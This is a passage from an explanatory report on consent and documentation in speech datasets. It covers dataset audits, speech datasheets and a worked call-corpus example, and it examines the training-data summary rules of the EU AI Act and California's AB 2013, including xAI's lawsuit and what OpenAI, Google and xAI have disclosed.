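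The audit also found that very few datasets describe a process for removing a recording, numbering new versions or retiring the dataset. Without a documented removal process, a speaker who finds her recording in a dataset has to work out whom to contact.

### Copyright and unreleased datasets

Agnew and colleagues collected about 150 audio-model papers posted online between May 2023 and May 2024. From these papers, they identified 175 datasets used for training or testing.

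| | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 80 | 61 | 31 |
| Scraped | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Median length | 59 hours | 19 hours | 64 hours |
| Judged likely to infringe copyright | 20% | 33% | 35% |

(Three more datasets combined music and speech.)

Two of the researchers separately judged each dataset. They read the original paper and anything else available online, and downloaded the data if that wasn't enough. They call their estimate of infringement conservative, but it is their opinion, not a court's, and training on a copyrighted recording may be lawful in some countries. Speech datasets did better than music datasets, probably in part because so many speech corpora come from LibriVox. Its recordings, or datasets made from them, appeared in 35 of the 59 speech papers.

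More than half of the 175 datasets appeared in only one paper. Starting with the few widely used corpora could improve documentation quickly, but it would leave many small ones that few outsiders have examined.

Many datasets are closed to outsiders. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets across all kinds of audio. The researchers who used them had not released 61, often without giving a reason. Public data can also be hard to inspect. In May 2024, the team tried to download AudioSet, a collection of links to YouTube clips, but YouTube's limits on automated access would have made the download take several months.

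The team also listened to samples. Many AudioSet clips were more than ten years old and had fewer than 1,000 views, and some showed children talking to the camera. The people who posted these videos had some privacy in practice, because hardly anyone would have come across them. A copyright check would not reveal this privacy concern, since the child's family might well own the video and have chosen its licence.

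Agnew and colleagues also built a website where people can search several prominent audio datasets for their own work. The site is more useful to a musician or podcaster whose name is in the metadata than to a speaker identified only by a code.

### What an audit of public data can miss

The audits' figures for scraping differ mainly because one is based on datasets and the other on hours. About a quarter of the speech datasets in Agnew and colleagues' survey came from scraping, whereas Longpre and colleagues trace more than two-thirds of speech hours to a single website. Their totals aren't comparable either, because Longpre and colleagues left out audio without transcripts, while Agnew and colleagues counted all 400,000 hours of VoxPopuli, a collection of mostly untranscribed European Parliament recordings.

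Auditors can also misread a document. Agnew and colleagues list no accent information for Common Voice, although contributors can describe their own accents on the site.

Even a careful reading of the documents can't establish what happened during collection. One dataset maker may have obtained signed consent forms but not mentioned them in a four-page conference paper. Another may write that "all participants gave informed consent" after showing them a vague sentence about research. The audits are strong evidence that developers can't learn about consent from the available documents, but weaker evidence about how many speakers consented.

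Public corpora may also differ from the private ones behind commercial products. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, close to the total for all 95 corpora in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit. A company with a large budget may have hired more actors and bought more licences than a university could, or it may have scraped more because nobody outside could check. The public audits don't show which is more common.

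### A datasheet designed for speech

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for AI datasets, modeled on the sheets that describe the properties of electronic components. The questions in their datasheet apply to any kind of data. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues added 28 questions for speech datasets after reviewing 220 of these datasets and 178 studies of fairness and diversity in speech technology.

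| Group | Examples of questions | Why speech needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation (3 questions) | Is the speech read aloud or spontaneous? Which groups of speakers did the makers choose, and how? | A model trained on careful reading may do badly on conversation |
| Composition (10) | How much speech did the makers record but leave out? Do speakers switch between languages? | An interview corpus may omit the interviewer, and recognisers often fail on words from another language |
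| Collection (5) | What microphones did people use? Was there background noise? Did speakers agree to publish their metadata? | Equipment changes the sound, and metadata may reveal a speech impairment |
| Preparation (6) | Did transcribers know the dialect? How did they write swearing and unfinished words? | Two people can transcribe the same sentence differently |
| Use, distribution and maintenance (4) | Did the makers redact the transcript, the audio or both? | A name deleted from a transcript is still audible in the recording |

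Some of these choices affect who ends up in a corpus. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research that found higher noise levels in American neighbourhoods with more poverty and unemployment. A filter that keeps only quiet recordings could therefore unintentionally remove more speech from poorer people. Emilia's makers, for instance, drop clips with poor sound, and a datasheet could prompt them to check whose clips those were.

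Transcription matters for similar reasons. In a study of German speech recognition that the paper cites, more than 15% of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the reference transcripts. If transcribers often misunderstand a dialect, a model can learn their mistakes, and a test may mark a correct transcription as wrong.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues applied the questions to five existing corpora and found that three of them defined "accent" differently from one another. Common Voice lets speakers describe their own accents, VoxPopuli uses country of origin, and LibriSpeech relies on how well a recogniser for standard English transcribed the speech. A developer who merged the three accent labels would be mixing identity, nationality and a machine's error rate. Only CORAAL, a corpus of African American English, had a clear explanation of its redactions. None of the five indicated whether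 it contained highly emotional or sensitive speech.

The researchers couldn't answer some questions because only the people who built a corpus know what they discarded or how they trained their transcribers. Those people therefore need to fill in a datasheet as they collect the data, since outsiders who try to write one years later can do little more than list what is missing.

The speech supplement is also incomplete without the general datasheet. Its only direct question about consent concerns the metadata. The questions about whether people agreed to be recorded, how they can withdraw, and what the data should not be used for are in the general datasheet. A dataset's maker could carefully answer all 28 speech questions without saying whether the speakers knew about the corpus.

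### What developers need from the documents

Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or closely related data, and checked the documentation of nine voice datasets against a list of 41 items. The interviewees used documentation differently depending on how they got their data.

"Chefs" create a dataset to someone's specification, and "diners" order one from a supplier. Both can ask questions or negotiate what the documents will contain. "Scavengers" look for free data because they can't afford commercial data, which one interviewee priced at tens of thousands of dollars. They often have only the documentation to rely on. "Hoarders" are organisations that accumulate recordings from their ordinary business in case the recordings become useful. They can't truthfully answer a datasheet's first question, which asks for the dataset's purpose,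 because the dataset never had one.

The documents lacked much of the information scavengers needed. Eight of the nine recorded the speakers' gender, but only two gave accents and only one gave nationality or age. They also had very little about where people made the recordings. A developer checking whether a recogniser would work for older people could have used at most one of the nine. One interviewee said, "Sometimes you really need to dig deeply into the corpus to find it."

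Reid and Williams wanted more detail about speakers because they were mainly interested in bias. That can conflict with privacy, since detailed metadata makes speakers easier to identify. Publishing totals for the whole corpus, such as the number of speakers over 60, is often a reasonable compromise. Developers can see which groups are missing without a full description attached to every voice, but only the corpus's maker can compare error rates by group.

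### A worked example: 200 hours of calls

Suppose a university team pays 160 adults in Glasgow to phone strangers and talk for half an hour. Each person appears in five of the published calls, so the corpus has 400 calls, or 200 hours. The table combines shortened questions from the general datasheet and the speech supplement.

| Question | The team's answer | What this rules out or makes unwise |
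|---|---|---|
| Why did you make the corpus? | To train and test speech recognition on everyday conversation | Assuming that callers expected synthetic speech |
| How much did you leave out? | 15 hours, because a caller withdrew or discussed someone else's health | Drawing conclusions about how often people discuss private matters |
| Who is speaking? | Adults aged 18 to 60 who say they grew up in Glasgow | Claiming that a model works for children, older people or other accents |
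| How did you record them? | On their own phones, at 8,000 samples a second, with a track for each caller | Building a studio-quality synthetic voice |
| What did both callers agree to? | Speech recognition and research on conversation, by universities or companies; no cloning and no speaker recognition | Copying a caller's voice or computing voiceprints to recognise callers |
| What did you redact? | Names, addresses and numbers, in both the audio and the transcripts | Relying on this corpus alone for a system that takes orders or payments |
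| Can callers withdraw after release? | Yes; we delete their calls from the next version and email registered users | Passing on copies to people who won't get the email |

Some answers are about permission and others are about quality. The consent form would let a company use the corpus to build a telephone agent for a restaurant, but the recordings contain no surnames or card numbers, so the company would need other recordings for those. A student studying interruptions also has permission, and the data is suitable because the separate tracks show exactly when each person starts talking.

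By contrast, a start-up that wants to clone voices would have far more audio of each caller than it needs, about 75 minutes if the two people in a call share the time equally. Only the consent form rules this use out, so a datasheet should give the form's wording and not just state that callers consented.

Withdrawal is complicated because every call contains two people. If the team deleted only the track of the person who objected, the other caller might still be heard repeating her news. Deleting the whole call protects her better but also removes speech from someone who was happy to take part. One withdrawal would remove five calls, or 2.5 hours, from the corpus. If ten people who had never spoken to one another withdrew, the team would lose 25 hours, an eighth of the corpus. A team that expects withdrawals could record extra calls at the start.

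The datasheet doesn't enforce any of these limits. If the team released the recordings under CC BY, a developer could clone a voice without breaking the copyright licence, even if the datasheet prohibited it. The team should put the bans on cloning and speaker recognition in an agreement that users accept before downloading. Anyone who makes a derived dataset should also have to copy the relevant datasheet answers into its documentation.

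### Documentation that software can read

A developer who combines 50 corpora is unlikely to read every datasheet closely. Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets, puts information such as the licence, the files and their contents into a fixed structure that software can search. Its responsible-AI extension, Croissant-RAI, adds 20 properties covering the data's life cycle, labelling, participation, safety and fairness, and compliance with regulations. Microsoft researchers and others have proposed a similar scheme called Open Datasheets.

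Hutiri and colleagues object that both schemes still depend on written descriptions, from which it is hard to extract details about consent, control or pay. In the Glasgow example, the team might write "callers agreed to research on speech recognition and conversation". A simple filter could check that the field was filled in, but not whether the sentence allowed cloning. Separate yes-or-no fields for speech recognition, synthesis and speaker recognition would make the filter reliable, provided the answers were true. The written explanation would still be useful for unusual cases. Structured fields can also spread mistakes. For example, the licence field on Emilia's page lists only the looser of two sets of terms.

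Another approach is to use software to answer the questions from the existing documents. Hutiri and colleagues designed their indicators partly for this purpose, because answering them by hand is slow. Current language models could probably do much of this work, including for older corpora whose creators no longer work on them. However, they could not supply consent information that is missing from the documents.

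### How many makers use these formats?

Adoption looks patchy. An interviewee in Reid and Williams's 2023 study complained that there was "no unified format" and that everybody had their own. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues concluded that the main problem was inconsistent adoption, not a flaw in any particular scheme. In 2025, Hutiri and colleagues wrote that the machine-readable standards were not yet widely used and that applying them to older datasets would take extensive effort.

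Some dataset makers do answer the datasheet questions, but their answers can mislead. *AudioTrust* (2025), a set of tests for models that process audio, follows the general datasheet. It states that the data contains no sensitive personal information because the researchers invented the private conversations. But some of the speech comes from Common Voice, so those voices belong to real volunteers, and the datasheet doesn't count a voice as sensitive in itself. It also describes the data as publicly released in one place and as awaiting release in another.

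Nobody appears to have counted how many speech datasets had a completed datasheet or a Croissant-RAI description in 2026. Such a count could mislead, because software can fill in a basic description with file names and a licence but almost no information about speakers. A better measure would be the share of datasets that answer the consent questions and attach the form people signed.

### Cost, honesty and enforcement

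The most common practical complaint is the amount of work involved. The combined speech template has 69 prompts before the sections on distribution and maintenance. This is a heavy burden for a community group with ten hours of recordings, though a much lighter one for a company with a million hours. A shorter list could cover the essentials for small projects: where the recordings came from, what speakers agreed to, which uses are off limits and how to have a recording removed. Most of the answers are easy to write down at the time but may be impossible to find years later.

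Answers that nobody can check are harder to deal with. A datasheet is the maker's own account, and a maker who misled speakers may also mislead developers. A datasheet from Lovo, for example, could have truthfully cited Fiverr's standard terms and left out the private messages. TEDI's distinction between a bare claim and one with evidence helps address this. A blank consent form, the recruitment message and the dates of any changes would let an outsider compare the claim with what speakers saw, without identifying them. For a valuable or sensitive corpus, an independent auditor could also inspect a sample of signed forms.

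Some makers also have a reason to keep their answers vague, because a plaintiff can quote those answers in a lawsuit, as happened with SoundHound's privacy policy. They would have less reason to be vague if customers or institutions required every maker to answer the same questions.

Critics can also fairly call a datasheet paperwork if dataset makers face no consequences for leaving it blank. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues accept that a datasheet can't make ethical decisions for anyone and present it as a way to inform discussion. There is some evidence that it can do this, as Reid and Williams cite an earlier study in which datasheets helped practitioners reflect on a dataset's ethical problems. Noticing these problems is useful only if practitioners can then reject the data or demand better terms.

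Even without a new law, conferences could refuse papers on new corpora that don't describe consent, hosting sites could ask for a removal contact before publishing a dataset, and companies could decline to buy recordings that come without the original consent form. These rules would work best for new public datasets, whose makers want publication, downloads or customers. They would do little about developers that scrape recordings for their own use and publish nothing. Mandatory summaries of training data are meant to narrow that gap.

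## Training-data disclosure laws in the European Union and California

Datasheets are voluntary, but two laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data even if they never release the data. The European Union's rule covers general-purpose AI models, and California's covers generative AI. Both apply to speech, but neither requires developers to disclose whether the people recorded agreed to AI training.

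### The EU rule

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training data. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A voice model that answers questions on any subject would normally qualify, but one that only transcribes speech might not. A developer might therefore be able to release a successor to Whisper without publishing a summary.

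The rule applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including those that give it away under an open-source licence. If a company modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become legally responsible for the result, it has to summarise only the data it added.

Developers must summarize their training data using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries should help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection rights. Developers must publish a summary by the day they release a model and update it if they train the model further on new data.

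The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and may leave gaps they can't reasonably fill if they explain why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Enforcement began that day as planned, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website where the research group AIAL grades the summaries.

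A developer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular recording was in the training data.

### What the template covers

| Type of information | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of audio | One of three bands: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million | The actual number of hours |
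| Public datasets | Names of large datasets, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it bought licences from rights holders, and whether they cover audio | The sellers and the recordings |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names of other datasets |
| Scraped data | The crawlers, dates, types of website and largest domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
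| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and with which services | The number of users |
| Synthetic data | Whether it trained on AI-generated material, and which models made it | The amount |

The bands for audio are so wide that Whisper's 680,000 hours would fall into the same one as a 20,000-hour corpus. Developers must report the soundtrack of a video under video, so a televised interview might not count towards the audio total. They must also describe the languages in the data, but they do not have to give the hours for each one, although OpenAI did so for Whisper.

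A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as audio, that the developer used. The threshold therefore rises with the total, so a developer that uses more public audio can leave larger datasets unnamed. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 hours of audio from public datasets, including the 25,886 validated hours of Common Voice and the 982 hours of LibriSpeech. The threshold is 3,000 hours, so the developer must name Common Voice but not LibriSpeech. If it then adds the 821,412 hours of speech in Unsupervised People's Speech, the threshold rises to 27,642 hours and it no longer has to name Common Voice.

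The European Commission asks developers for little information about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about them. This reasoning applies to a broadcaster that sells its archive, but not to the guests it interviewed. A summary also would not help someone overheard in a call that a developer bought from a company like Neon, because the developer could describe the purchase as private audio from a third party without naming the seller.

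For scraped data, developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a site that isn't on the list.

It is unclear how developers should report machine-made transcripts. They must disclose training on another model's output but need not disclose using a model to clean or enrich data. OpenAI arguably did both when it trained Whisper large-v3 on 4 million hours of audio that an earlier version had transcribed.

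The template has no field about consent, and personal data appears only as an example of what developers might include when describing datasets they don't name.

### California's AB 2013

California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a summary on their own website before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. The law also covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, which together cover:

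- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which developers may give a range;
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
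- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when it collected the data, whether it is still collecting, and when it first used the data;
- whether it used synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, which is more direct than anything in the EU template. A "yes" would not reveal whose information the data contains, however. The law also uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy law, which includes audio but excludes much of what people have made public, so a developer might not count a guest's voice in a published podcast.

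The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt small companies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may also cover businesses that substantially modify another company's model. A start-up that retrains an open speech model to take restaurant orders might therefore have to publish a summary.

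AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether a missing summary would count as one violation or many. The EU's maximum fine is a much greater threat to a large developer.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law:

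- forces it to speak about its products, in breach of the First Amendment;
- takes its trade secrets without compensation;
- is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused xAI's request to block California's training-transparency law while the case continues. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. For its trade-secret claim, xAI had to show that the law would force it to reveal specific information that qualified as secret, but PPC Land reports that the claim was too abstract. Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

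The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the law requires a "high-level summary" but leaves open how much detail the state can demand. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and the constitutional questions would remain open whichever side wins.

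### What developers have published

Compliance with the EU rule started slowly. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their data, far short of the template. AIAL has since found 80 summaries, but none for another 46 models that it believes need one. Those 46 include two speech models, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic and Almawave's Velvet 2B Speech.

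OpenAI now uses the template in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Google uses it in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). GPT-6 Astra produces text, but OpenAI trained it partly on audio.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 2 September 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Date of EU release | 3 September 2026 | November 2025 |
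| Description of audio | Conversational, narrated, instructional and informational | Speech recordings and sound effects |
| Public audio datasets named | None | None |
| Scraped domains named | None; types of website only | None; sectors only |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT, including audio | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini |

OpenAI's summary is slightly more informative about audio. It lists more than a million hours each of audio and video, the top band, and distinguishes conversation from narration. Google defines audio as "sound that has been recorded and digitized", which would be true of any audio dataset. It also uses one summary for a family of models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so readers can't tell which recordings went into which model. Google does not mention YouTube, although it told the New York Times in 2024 that it trained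 models on some YouTube content.

xAI has published EU summaries too, although it opposes California's law. It released its *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) on the same day as the model it covers, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. For its general model, Grok 4.5, xAI reported more than a million hours of audio and used all six of the template's data-source categories. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the size bands often group very different models together.

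AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while those for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok Voice both got C+ and C. Smaller projects, such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades. These projects work mainly with text and open data, so their sources are easier to list than those of a million hours of speech.

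The California disclosures contain even less about speech. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one short page. It names no dataset or owner, mentions audio once, in a list of data types, and states that the data "may include personal information". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general. Goodwin expects other developers to copy these early examples, which would make vague answers the norm unless the state objects.

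### Reading the GPT-6 Astra summary

Suppose a woman was a guest on a podcast and wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on that episode. She can learn from the summary that the data included publicly available conversations, but not which ones. If she also talks to ChatGPT, she can learn from the summary that OpenAI may train on her audio unless she opts out. She could easily miss this, because OpenAI answers "no" to the question about interactions with the model and lists ChatGPT under a separate question about its other products, which it answers "yes".

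The summary also gives her the address of OpenAI's Irish company, where she can send a data protection request. She would then depend on OpenAI being able to find her voice among more than a million hours of audio.

A dataset maker such as Mozilla would learn that OpenAI used public "speech or audiovisual datasets" with transcripts or captions. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, which it used for text. This is hard to reconcile with the 3% rule, because if no public audio dataset exceeded 3% of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them (33 datasets at 3% each would make up only 99%). Mozilla can't tell whether OpenAI used that many, counted transcripts as text, or left out an audio dataset it should have named.

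The AI Office can ask OpenAI about this and demand corrections. It could also ask for the missing domain names. The template's instructions clearly call for a list of names in the form "example.com", and OpenAI does not follow them because it gives only types of site for its main sources, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". In its defense, OpenAI could cite the Commission's notice, which in places describes the list as a summary in "narrative form".

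OpenAI's EU and California disclosures also give different start dates for data collection. The EU disclosure for GPT-6 Astra lists a collection period for scraped data that starts in about March 2013. In the California disclosure, OpenAI states that it began collecting data for its systems in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to old web pages that OpenAI obtained later, but neither document explains the difference.

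A data protection regulator could not learn from any of this what speakers had agreed to, though it could use its own powers to demand records. The Commission has begun using its powers under the AI Act. In August 2026 it asked leading developers for information about safety, cybersecurity and copyright compliance, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AIAL reports that the AI Office is also investigating the summaries.

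### How much detail is reasonable?

Developers say detailed summaries would help their competitors. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI as saying that AB 2013 hands rivals "a roadmap". Finding good training data takes time and money, and the company told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

This concern is reasonable for a list of obscure podcasts that a developer spent months finding, but much less convincing for YouTube or LibriVox, which every speech developer knows about. The EU template also lets developers keep the exact mix of sources secret, which may be more valuable than the names. California argues that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the state, argues that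 the law informs users without placing an undue burden on the company.

Cost is a stronger objection to lists of individual works. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a separate bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on, and argues that the necessary information often doesn't exist. Most scraped corpora also lack a record of speakers' names. But a scraper needs a recording's web address to download it, so saving the address takes little extra work. Three researchers did this for more than a million podcast episodes when they built DuplexChat, so a company can afford to keep such a list, though it may be unable to rebuild one for data it collected years ago.

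Publishing the list could also create security risks, because someone who knew which small websites a developer regularly scraped could plant misleading recordings there. It would also help strangers find the people in a corpus, as the VoxCeleb address lists do. Speakers have good reason to want developers to keep such a list but not publish all of it.

A private lookup would avoid most of these problems. A speaker could submit the web address of an interview, and the developer would say only whether it had used that recording. Developers have resisted this kind of disclosure too. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse,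 since a rival would learn little from an answer about one interview. However, a developer would need to stop rivals from submitting thousands of addresses.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure won't make developers accountable while their practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. For speech, these include the choice of filters. Even a complete list of source websites would not reveal that a developer had discarded most recordings with a certain accent because its software scored them as poor quality.

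### Can a speaker tell from the source?

Naming a source is most useful to speakers when the source contains few voices. If a developer disclosed that it had used LJ Speech, Linda Johnson would know that it had used her voice, because the corpus contains only her voice. But LJ Speech has only about 24 hours of audio, so the EU rule would require a developer to name it only if the developer's public audio came to less than 800 hours, and developers of large speech models are unlikely to use so little.

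Disclosing the domains a developer scraped could help an organisation that runs its own website. Te Hiku Media asked where OpenAI had obtained Whisper's Māori recordings, and a full list of domains would have shown whether OpenAI had scraped Te Hiku's site, but not whether it had used copies of Te Hiku's broadcasts from YouTube or social media. The template also lets developers omit the domains that supplied the least content, which probably include many small community sites.

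For large platforms, the answer depends on how often someone appears there. Suppose a developer named a podcast platform and added, as neither law requires, that it had used a tenth of the episodes. If it chose them at random, a guest on one episode would have a 10% chance of being in the data. A host with 20 episodes would have a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The host could be fairly confident that the developer had used her voice, but the guest could not. Developers don't choose recordings at random, so a clear speaker with a good microphone would probably have a higher chance of being used than someone calling in from a car.

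Even the host would have only a probability that the developer had used a particular episode, which might justify asking the developer for more information but would not be proof. A plaintiff in Illinois would still need the developer's records. The guest would need to look up her episode's address, which she would not have if she had been recorded without knowing where the audio went.
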